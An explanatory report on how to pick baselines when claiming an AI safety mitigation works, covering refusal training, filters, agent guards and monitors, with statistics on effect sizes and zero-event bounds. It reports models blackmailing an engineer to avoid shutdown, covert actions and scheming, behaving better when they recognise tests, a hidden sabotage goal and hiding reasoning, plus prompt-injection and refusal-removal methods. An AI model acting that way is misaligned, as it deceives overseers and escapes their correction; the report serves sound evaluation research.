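# Choosing the baseline when claiming that an AI safety mitigation works

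## What the claim that a mitigation works compares

In AI safety, a mitigation is anything a developer adds to a model, or to the system around it, to make harm less likely. Developers report how well their mitigations work in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a model's release, and researchers do the same in papers. The result is usually a rate, such as attackers succeeding in 2% of their attempts with the mitigation in place. To judge whether the mitigation had any effect, one has to compare that rate with the rate in a system or situation without it. There are several ways to get this second rate, and they can lead to very different conclusions.

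This report considers four kinds of mitigation. Refusal training changes the model itself by training it on examples of declined requests, so that it refuses when a user asks how to build a bomb. A filter leaves the model unchanged and adds a classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. If the user presents the bomb question as a scene for a novel and the model starts to comply, the filter cuts the answer off. Agent guards protect models that act through tools. For example, an assistant with access to an inbox may open an email in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to forward all invoices to an outside address. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this attack agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. The guard inspects what the agent reads or does and can block the forwarding. A monitor flags suspicious behaviour for review. If a coding agent works on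 a company's software overnight, the monitor scores every step, and an engineer who checks in the morning finds the deletion of a backup at the top of a list.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, its members typically layer several mitigations. "Without the mitigation" can therefore mean either without the one being evaluated or without any of them.

### One situation, two outcomes

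The standard definition of an effect comes from statistics. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, took a unit u (a person, a household, a plot of land), a treatment t and a control c. He wrote Y_t(u) for the outcome that the unit would have under the treatment and Y_c(u) for the outcome that the same unit would have under the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference:

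Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

For a filter, the unit could be one conversation with one attacker, with Y equal to 1 if the attacker gets the harmful answer and 0 if not. Suppose the filter is on and the attacker doesn't get the answer. If he would have got it without the filter, the effect is 0 − 1 = −1, meaning the filter prevented one harm. If the model would have refused anyway, the effect is 0 − 0 = 0. An observer can't tell these two cases apart, because only the outcome with the filter happened. The outcome that would have followed without the mitigation is called the counterfactual. Holland called the impossibility of observing both outcomes for the same unit the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

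Under this definition, as Holland writes, "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". A filter therefore has an effect only relative to some c, and a claim that leaves out c is incomplete.

Holland saw two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the unit behaves the same way every time. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on, for example, assumes it would otherwise have stayed off. The other is to give t to some units and c to others, and use the difference between the averages, E(Y_t) − E(Y_c), to estimate the average effect rather than the effect on a single unit. Most tests of mitigations take this second approach. Testers aim a few hundred attacks at the mitigated system and a few hundred at a comparator, or baseline, which supplies the average for c. Each condition in such a test is called an arm.

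Neal, in *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference*, explains the difficulty by the impossibility of rewinding time and giving the same unit the other treatment. A tester can nearly do this with an AI agent by restoring a saved state and running the agent from there. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did so in *AGENT-RISK*, and also measured the error in estimates made without this method. They logged 7,200 episodes of an agent working in a sandbox with no guard active, and about 34% of the episodes contained a violation of the sandbox's policy. Their guards refuse risky steps and let the agent try again. Logs of an unguarded agent don't show what it would do after a refusal, so anyone with only the logs has to guess. If we assume that no violation follows a refusal, the stricter of the two guards reduces the harm rate to 10%. Restarting the blocked episodes from saved states gave a rate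 of 15.8%, and live runs with the guard on gave 16.5%. The estimate based on that assumption was therefore a reduction of 24 percentage points, while the actual reduction was about 18.

In practice, these are the comparators that stand in for the missing outcome:

- The same model without safety training. This can be a base model, which has only gone through pretraining, or a helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.
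- The prior version, meaning the developer's previous released model or product.
- The unfiltered model: same model, filter off.
- The undefended agent: same model, same tools and same scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, its memory and a loop in which to act), guard off.
- A random policy, which picks actions by chance, or a do-nothing policy, which takes none.
- For monitors, no monitor at all, review of randomly chosen cases, or a cheaper monitor.
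- A world without the model, in which people still have search engines, textbooks and other companies' models. The risk that a model adds to such a baseline is its marginal risk.

### What both arms have to share

A comparator is a fair stand-in only to the extent that the mitigation is its only difference from the mitigated system. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10, applies the same standard to medicine, where the test and control groups should be alike in every variable that could influence the outcome, except for the treatment. For an AI mitigation, the variables to hold fixed are the model, the scaffold, the tasks, the attacker's budget and the grader.

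The model and scaffold can be hard to keep the same across a comparison. A provider can change the model behind an unchanged product name, and a change to the scaffold can be as small as a sentence. When Zhao and colleagues announced the guard in their agent's prompt, 181 of 400 episodes ended in an abort, more than predicted from logs of episodes without the announcement. Comparing an agent that is told about its guard with an unguarded agent therefore measures the combined effect of the guard and the announcement.

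A comparison can also mislead if some of its test prompts are harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier evaluation and found many that harm nobody, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers these prompts fails the test without doing any harm. If refusal training makes the model decline them, measured harm falls, but that part of the drop is a loss of usefulness. Testing the model on the same prompts with and without the training doesn't correct this.

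The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter more than anything else in a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to do what it has learned to refuse) with attack success rates of 89% and 31%. The jailbreak that scored 89% had 392 responses to each harmful request to choose from, and the other had one. A request that works only 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, about 98%. The same applies to mitigations. If testers count a request as successful when any of 50 attempts works on the unfiltered model, but give the filtered model a single attempt, almost any filter will look good. It also matters whether an attack success rate is the share of attempts that worked or the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked, because the two can differ enormously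 for the same system.

Then there is the grader, usually another language model, which decides whether an attack succeeded. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as successes. The measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both truly fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The grader's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed failures on the second. Comparisons of a model with and without a mitigation are prone to this sort of error because mitigations often change how a model words its answers. When the true failure rate is low, false alarms make up most of the measured rate. If the grader's false positive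 rate is 2%, a mitigation that stops every attack still has a measured failure rate of 2%.

### Absolute and relative reduction

Write p_c for the rate of successful attacks with the comparator and p_m for the rate with the mitigation. There are two common ways to express the fall:

absolute reduction = p_c − p_m

relative reduction = (p_c − p_m) / p_c

In an invented example, testers make 1,000 attack attempts against a chatbot with a new filter, and 20 succeed, an attack success rate of 2%. They make the same number of attempts against each of three comparators.

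| Comparator | Its rate | Rate with the new filter | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, no filter | 80% | 2% | 78 points | 97.5% |
| Prior version, with the old filter | 4% | 2% | 2 points | 50% |
| Same model, new filter off | 2% | 2% | 0 points | 0% |

The filter looks excellent, modest or worthless depending on the row, and all three rows are correct. The top row compares a model that has neither refusal training nor a filter with one that has both, so it measures their combined effect. A developer who labeled that result "our new filter" would be crediting the filter with the effect of refusal training. A customer about to upgrade can use the middle row to see what to expect, but it mixes the filter's effect with that of anything else that changed between the versions. Only the bottom row isolates the filter, and in that comparison the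 filter did nothing against these attacks.

The same relative reduction can also correspond to very different absolute reductions. A fall from 40% to 20% and a fall from 0.04% to 0.02% are both 50% relative reductions, but over a million attempts the first prevents 200,000 harmful answers and the second prevents 200. Still, the relative reduction may carry over better from testing to real use. If real attackers are less skilled than the testers and start from a lower success rate, a filter that stops half of the successful attacks in testing may still stop half, but it will no longer lower the rate by 20 points. When the comparator's rate is zero, the relative reduction is undefined because its formula divides by that rate. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists reporting only the absolute difference as one of the current recommendations for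 studies with zero events.

### Less harm, and little enough harm

People often offer evidence that a mitigation reduces harm as if it showed that the system is safe enough, or the reverse. Showing a reduction requires a comparator, while showing that the system is safe enough requires comparing the residual risk (the risk that remains with the mitigation in place) with a threshold. In established risk management, an organisation usually sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, later judges the risk against those criteria, and mitigates until the risk is acceptable (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). That judgement doesn't depend on how large the risk was before mitigation.

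The sandbox experiment of Zhao and colleagues has a case of each. They declared in advance that they would approve a guard only if the upper 95% bound on its harm rate was no more than 25% and the agent still completed enough of its tasks. The milder guard brought harm down from about 34% to 28.8% in live runs. It worked, and it failed. The stricter guard, at 16.5%, passed. (Anyone who had guessed that a refusal ends the matter would have put the milder guard just under 24.5% and, taking that figure at face value, approved it.)

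Conversely, the invented filter in the bottom row of the table is useless, but the system is safe enough without it if a 2% attack success rate is tolerable for that product. Whether it is tolerable depends on factors that an attack success rate doesn't measure, such as how many people will try, how hard they will try and how bad a success would be. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to model residual risk by combining test results with expert estimates of how many adversaries there are and how much effort they would put in.

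### Could the test have shown a failure?

That bottom row could also mean that the filter works but the attacks were too weak for any defence to make a difference. Drug trials face the same ambiguity. The property that resolves it is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one, which ICH E10 calls assay sensitivity and this report calls test sensitivity.

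If a trial can't detect differences between treatments, how much that matters depends on what the trial is meant to prove. If a drug beats a placebo, the trial evidently could detect a difference. If a new drug merely does as well as an old one, either both worked or neither worked under the conditions of that trial. FDA also points to the incentives. Careless conduct tends to blur differences, which hurts a sponsor trying to show that a drug is superior and can help one trying to show that it is no worse. The suggested remedy is a trial with three arms: the new drug, a drug of known effect and a placebo. A difference between the known drug and the placebo shows that the trial could detect an effect. Evidence that a drug lacks some side effect has the same weakness, so a trial meant to provide it should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause the side effect.

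Similarly, in AI, a low attack success rate with a defence is weak evidence that the defence works if the rate without it was low too. The undefended arm both supplies the missing average and shows that the attacks can succeed. A developer who reports only that a new model is as robust as the last one has the same problem as the sponsor with two similar drugs, and needs an arm in which the attacks clearly succeed.

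A test can be sensitive only to older attacks. NIST reports that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested hijacking attacks much better than the version before it. When NIST's AI centre wrote new attacks specifically for the upgraded model, the attack success rate rose dramatically. Comparisons should therefore give the attacker the same budget in each arm, rather than the same list of attacks, because a fixed list favours whichever system was developed after it.

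### When nothing got through

Many tests end with no successful attacks, but a rate of 0% does not show that the risk is gone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made this point about surgery in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. They reminded readers of the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

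The rule assumes that each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p. The chance of no successes in n attempts is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the limit p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no successes in 110 attempts, the limit is 3/110, or about 2.7%, so the tester can't rule out the invented chatbot's 2% rate. Getting the limit below 1% takes 300 attempts with no successes, and getting it below 0.1% takes 3,000.

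That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but 110 rewordings of one attack are closer to a single attempt than to 110. Splitting the data also raises the limit. If half of the 110 attempts were in English and half in other languages, the limit for each half would be 5.5%. The limit is also pessimistic and should not be read as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object that such cautious bounds can backfire when used in further calculations, and prefer using all the available information about how likely the event was to begin with.

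When a mitigated system has no observed failures, comparing it with a baseline that does have failures can help show how much the mitigation reduces risk. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* gives examples in which the treated group has no events and the control group has them in 10% of cases. With 0 events in 20 treated cases and 2 in 20 control cases, one standard method gives a 95% interval of 0.04 to 2.96 for the ratio of the two rates, so the treatment might have removed nearly all of the risk or almost tripled it. With 0 in 200 and 20 in 200, the interval is 0.007 to 0.35, which corresponds to a relative reduction of at least 65%.

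## Refusal training compared with the same model without it

Refusal training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so a tester cannot switch it off and resend the same request, as they could with a filter. They have to compare the model with a second one, which usually differs in more than its refusals. Developers and researchers use four kinds of comparison model: a base model, a helpful-only model, a released model whose refusals someone has since trained away, and a model that had the same training apart from the safety data.

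### Base models

A base model has only learned to continue text. Comparing it with a finished chat model measures the effect of refusal training together with the rest of the chat model's training, much of which teaches it to follow instructions. A base model asked how to make a poison may answer, but it may also write more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper. Most tests would count those questions as a harmless response, although they have nothing to do with safety. A base model will also sometimes refuse a harmful request, because its training text includes people and chatbots declining requests.

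A comparison between models with and without refusal training can reflect many other differences between them, as a war-game study from the GPT-4 era shows. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play the leaders of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Four of the five models had gone through safety training, and the fifth, GPT-4-Base, was a base model. In the scenario that began without a conflict, nuclear strikes made up about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions and none of GPT-4's.

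This result can't be attributed to safety training alone, because GPT-4 was also trained to follow instructions and the two models' simulations differed. GPT-4-Base had a smaller context window, so Rivera and colleagues left the history of past actions out of its prompts, though their checks suggest that this made little difference. GPT-4-Base also took far fewer actions, about 290 per simulation compared with GPT-4's 760, based on the published counts and percentages. One of its justifications for a nuclear attack ended "We have it! Let's use it." This may be text written in character rather than evidence of a stable preference for war.

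The result also depends on the measure. Rivera and colleagues combined all actions into an escalation score, in which a nuclear strike adds 60 points and a de-escalating action subtracts 2. GPT-4-Base averaged 19.1 and GPT-4 averaged 9.8, but GPT-3.5, which did have safety training, averaged 20.9. They reported GPT-4-Base separately because they didn't consider it representative of deployed models. They included it to warn about what might happen if someone undid a model's safety training, which is a different question from how well the training works while it is in place.

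### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model removes the largest of these problems, since it follows instructions as the finished model does. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) define the ideal version, a "pre-mitigation model", as one that refuses no requests and is at least about as capable as the released model on topics where the released model doesn't refuse. They add that such a model may not exist. If developers train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, they have no saved copy that is already helpful but doesn't yet refuse, so they have to make a helpful-only model separately.

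The comparison therefore also includes the effects of this separate training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for both versions on several biology tests. At predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the released model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only model 0.35. At predicting which coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, the released model scored 0.42 and the helpful-only model 0.45. Refusals can hardly raise a score, so they don't explain the first result. Either the helpful-only model was slightly worse at the task or the scores vary by chance. OpenAI reports the higher of the two protein scores as its main result, which is sensible for judging how dangerous the model could be but would be a poor way to estimate the effect of the refusals.

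OpenAI uses these models to judge danger. At its highest risk level in biology, it tests models on tasks that it has often trained them to refuse, so a low score from the released model could mean either that it can't do the task or that it won't. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that tested Astra before release, also received a helpful-only copy and ran its capability tests with OpenAI's filters off.

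For the risk level below that, OpenAI corrects the scores for refusals afterwards by counting each refusal as a correct answer. One of these tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the sort of laboratory knowledge that people pick up only by experience. Astra's published scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, which leaves three ways to score it:

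| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38/60 | 63.3% |
| Leave them out | 38/44 | 86.4% |
| Count them as right | 54/60 | 90.0% |

OpenAI's threshold for concern on this test is 80%, the score of an expert consensus. Astra scores below it if refusals count as wrong and above it otherwise. On the three other tests in the group, correcting for refusals raised the score but left it below the threshold. SecureBio leaves refusals out, which assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the rest. OpenAI counts them as right to get a conservative upper bound, so that safety training can't make a capable model look harmless. But this also raises the model's score when it refuses a question it would have got wrong. Astra refused more than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large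 jumps in some of its reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

The helpful-only model's compliance rate is nearly useless for measuring what refusal training prevents, because it is close to 100% by design. If the released model complies with 10% of harmful requests, testers can infer a reduction of about 90 percentage points without running the helpful-only model. Running it becomes informative when they also check the quality of its answers, because refusing to write instructions for a nerve agent prevents little if the helpful-only model's instructions wouldn't work.

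### Capability and refusal together

Bowen and colleagues therefore want developers to publish two kinds of result: what the model can do before mitigations, and how reliably it refuses after them. The first matters even when the second is good, because attackers can get around refusals with jailbreaks, through services that let customers fine-tune a model, or by stealing the weights. The two results can combine in four ways, and Bowen and colleagues draw a different conclusion from each. (Access through an API means that customers can use the model but don't get its weights.)

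| | Refuses reliably | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capabilities found** | Probably safe to offer through an API or with open weights | May be safe now, but needs better mitigations before a more capable successor |
| **Dangerous capabilities found** | May be safe through a restricted API if the weights are secure | Needs stronger mitigations before any deployment |

A developer who tests only capabilities may find nothing dangerous and never learn that the refusals don't work. Testing only refusals doesn't show what capabilities someone would get by stealing the weights.

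Bowen and colleagues surveyed the documentation of leading models in early 2025 and found that developers rarely reported both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. OpenAI came closest, with detailed comparisons in its system card for o1. Google gave only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. It wrote that refusals had become more frequent but gave no rate, and its cloud platform let customers fine-tune the model on unrestricted data. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for weapons-related knowledge, but didn't specify how often they still refused and gave no post-mitigation results. Meta summarized its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without specifying which version it had tested. Alibaba's evaluation of Qwen was cursory, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for V3. Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Safety Institute mostly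 had access only to the mitigated models.

In its cybersecurity tests, Meta described some of its models as running "without guardrails", yet they persistently refused requests, so they had probably kept some safety training. Leftover refusals in a pre-mitigation model shrink the measured effect of the mitigation and make the model look less capable than it is.

Bowen and colleagues then applied their scheme to four models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. As outsiders they had no pre-mitigation versions, so they used WMDP-Chem as a proxy. It is a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, mild enough that the released models almost never refuse them. GPT-4o and o1 answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%. To test refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests of the kind an attacker might make,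 and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about 50% of these requests, and the other three models with 10–15%.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the researchers' summary of their work, compares these figures with two limits, 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, which it calls arbitrary. By these limits, GPT-4o needs stronger mitigations before any deployment, o1 could be deployed behind an API, and the other two models might be safe even with open weights. If the accuracy limit is 80% instead, no model is too capable, and GPT-4o's refusals need to improve only in time for its successors. Whether the measurements support keeping GPT-4o on the market therefore depends on the accuracy limit.

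The case study gives stronger evidence that GPT-4o's refusals are weak than that any other model is safe. Compliance of 10–15% on 39 questions means about five answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 27%, and that range includes the 20% limit. GPT-4o's 20 or so answers are too many to attribute to chance. A more basic weakness is in the proxy for capability, because multiple-choice scores from a released model give only a lower bound on what its pre-mitigation version could do, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe enough to release with open weights.

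One objection Bowen and colleagues answer is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so testing can stop if the unmitigated model can't do serious harm or if the mitigated model reliably refuses. They reply that evaluations should also help developers plan. A company whose current model is harmless still needs to know whether its refusals will hold when a later model can do serious harm, and a company with strong refusals still needs to prepare for their failure. This seems right, but it concerns future models and worst cases. An objector could still say that one strong result can be enough for today's deployment decision.

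Another objection is that capability tests miss abilities that better prompting or tools could bring out. Bowen and colleagues would treat the results as lower bounds on capability and keep a safety margin. They propose strict access controls to address the worry that a helpful-only model is itself dangerous to create and store. They concede that their scheme deals with misuse by people and may reveal little about a model that deceives its testers.

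### Refusals trained away afterwards

When a model's weights are public, outsiders can approximate a helpful-only model themselves. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama 3 models on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and afterwards it refused none. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions barely changed, from 54% to 52%. The 70B version's refusal rate fell from 85% to 6%, and its accuracy stayed at 64%.

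This comparator also reflects whatever else the model learned from the 55 examples. Because they are detailed harmful answers, the model may comply more readily than one that never had refusal training. Some refusals can also remain, as with Llama 3.3 70B, which still refused 21% of the 39 open-ended chemistry questions. Stable multiple-choice scores don't rule out damage to longer answers. On the open-ended questions, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 15% to 5%, although it had almost stopped refusing. Bowen and colleagues put little trust in the open-ended scores, with good reason, since their automatic grader recorded another model as refusing 84% of the questions and answering 18% correctly, which totals more than 100%.

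For open-weight models, however, this comparator is also a realistic threat, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same fine-tuning. The 55 examples are therefore strong evidence against a claim that refusal training keeps an openly released model from helping attackers, even if the training works well in the model as released.

### Twins

The cleanest design is to train two models in the same way from the same starting point, but include refusal training for only one of them. Any difference between the models is then due to refusal training or to chance variation between training runs.

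OpenAI used this design to compare refusal training with a possible replacement. Its reasoning model o3, which had gone through refusal training, gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise. It refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, propose training the model to judge its own answer rather than the user's intent. For each answer, one grader gives a safety score s and another a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward in training is

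r = h × s

An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it doesn't help. The model does best by giving whatever help is safe, or by explaining its refusal and suggesting alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models, one with refusals and the other with a method they call safe-completion. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training the same. They then gave both models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on plainly benign and plainly malicious ones.

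They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, and saw broadly similar patterns. Because those two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, that comparison alone couldn't show that the new method was responsible. Comparing the twins could show this, and the results from the released models gave some assurance that the effect wasn't limited to a laboratory experiment.

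Even with twins, the scoring can make the comparison uneven. Yuan and colleagues measured helpfulness only on answers that the grader had marked as safe. If the refusal twin answers the hardest prompts unsafely, those answers are left out of its helpfulness average, while the other twin's safe but cautious answers to the same prompts stay in. The two averages then cover different sets of prompts, which matched training can't correct. The study also had no twin without safety training, so it can show that one method beats the other on dual-use prompts, but not how much harm either prevents.

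In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used many such comparisons to find out which safety training data work. They studied harm that an AI agent does on its own initiative rather than at a user's request. In fictional dilemmas, models such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Sonnet 4 chose the harmful option 22% of the time, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

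Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faces a similar dilemma and resists the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated responses with an extra instruction to the assistant, for example to weigh its uncertainty and respect human rules, and deleted the instruction before training. These responses contained more explicit ethical reasoning, and training on the best version lowered the rate to about 3%.

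The fall from 22% to 15% is between a model with no extra training and one with some, so it includes any effect of further training itself. The twin comparison is between 15% and 3%. Both of those models started from Sonnet 4 and learned from the same kind of dilemma, and the assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts but explained itself differently. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of these measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts, so dataset size is unlikely to explain the difference.

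They got an equally large improvement from a much smaller dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice. To see which steps in making this dataset mattered, they left out one at a time. When Claude didn't revise the users' questions, the harmful rate was 2%, within the margin of error. When it didn't rewrite the final answers to fit Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%, which they describe as 19 times the rate with the full procedure.

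In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs before the usual fine-tuning. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In comparisons of this type, the baseline skips the documents, so it gets less training as well as different training. Giving it the same amount of neutral text would separate the two effects. Later training might also erase the difference, but the advantage of the documents persisted when they put four versions of a smaller model through the same reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

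When refusal training is tested by comparing one model with and without it, the measured effect may still depend on the starting model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand.

The choice of test can also favour the trained model if its training resembled the test, because the test then becomes less sensitive to that model's misalignment. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on dilemmas resembling the test, it did better on the test but not on separate automated audits. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached a blackmail rate near zero with such training. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never trained on these dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues consider this sort of training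 risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

### When safety training makes tests easier to recognise

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use, even if it never trained on that test. If safety training makes it better at detecting tests, and it behaves better when it detects one, the safety-trained model will score well even if it is no safer in real use.

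OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study of training against scheming, done with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Versions of o3 and o4-mini learned to read and reason about a short set of rules before acting. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. As a proxy for scheming, the researchers counted covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They compared each model before and after the training on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different people had built independently of the training environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

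Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) also reports how often the models mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being evaluated. With the training, this rose from 2.3% to 4.5% of samples for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed such thoughts from o3's reasoning, and rarer when they inserted them. Recognising a test therefore changes o3's behaviour, and the training had made recognition more common.

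How much of the improvement could this explain? Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, q_a its rate of covert actions in those runs, and q_u its rate in the rest. The measured rate is

a × q_a + (1 − a) × q_u

In ordinary use there is no test to recognise, so q_u, the rate of covert action when o3 has not recognised a test, is the better guide. Suppose, as an extreme case, that o3 never acts covertly once it has recognised a test, and that training changed only how often it does so. Before training, o3 recognised the test in 2.3% of runs and acted covertly in 13%, so q_u would be 13% / (1 − 0.023), or 13.3%. After training, it recognised the test in 4.5% of runs, so the rate of covert action should be (1 − 0.045) × 13.3%, or 12.7%. To reach the 0.4% measured after training, o3 would have to recognise the test in about 97% of runs.

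o3's stated recognition is therefore much too rare to explain most of the fall, at least if it is spread evenly across the tests. Unstated recognition could explain more, but counting mentions can't detect it.

The true effect may be smaller than the tests suggest. OpenAI also tried the training on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, where deception might mean claiming to have fixed a user's code without having done so. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a 55% relative reduction, compared with 97% for o3's covert actions. The two measurements use different methods, so the gap isn't a direct estimate of how much the tests overstate the effect. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller, but it lists test awareness as one possible factor. The reduction would also be smaller if the training carried over poorly from staged dilemmas to everyday chat.

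A model's awareness of being evaluated can also rise without any safety training. In an experimental OpenAI run that trained only for capabilities, the share of samples mentioning evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. The anti-scheming study compared the model before and after training, so it can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of training for longer. A comparison with a copy of the original model given the same amount of unrelated training could separate the two.

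The researchers did test one model with a known fault. They trained a version of o4-mini to have a hidden goal, sabotaging its successor, and then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, but when they probed further they still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. In a separate experiment, they took the anti-scheming model without the hidden goal and trained it further on tasks such as coding. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. Apollo Research recommends checking how safety training interacts with the rest of the training.

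Both checks on awareness rely on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. If such a model rarely mentioned being tested, that would be weaker evidence that it hadn't recognised the test.

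## A new version compared with the version before it

When a developer releases a new model, the system card usually compares the model's safety scores with those of the model it replaces. Users can learn from that comparison what to expect from the upgrade, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one mitigation, because abilities, training data, scaffold, refusal training and filters may all change at once.

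The comparison is still useful. It takes little extra work because the developer already has the old model and the tests. It also matches what users experience. Someone who doesn't get the new model will usually keep using the old one, so the old version is a more realistic counterfactual for them than a helpful-only model they could never have used.

Comparing a new version with the one before it can also reveal regressions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the new model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also more willing to comment on people's health when they shared pictures of their bodies. The standard instructions in the Claude app reduced both problems, but customers who build on the model directly don't get those instructions. If Anthropic had only checked the model against a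 fixed pass mark, it might have missed both changes.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but an agent could complete each one safely. OpenAI counted how often an agent caused a misaligned outcome, such as leaking data or making a purchase without authorisation. It ran both models with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default, which consists of instructions on when the agent should stop and ask the user.

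| Outcome | Confirmation policy | Sol | Astra | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | Off | 18.8% | 3.4% | 15.4 points | 82% |
| Any misaligned outcome | On | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0 points | 63% |
| Unauthorised transactions | Off | 38.0% | 6.8% | 31.2 points | 82% |
| Unauthorised transactions | On | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.1 points | 42% |

Astra did better in every row. The rows with the policy on are the relevant ones for someone switching from Sol to Astra with the default settings, and they show a much smaller improvement. Comparing Sol without the policy to Astra with it would give an 89% reduction in unauthorised transactions, but this would credit the upgrade with the effect of the policy.

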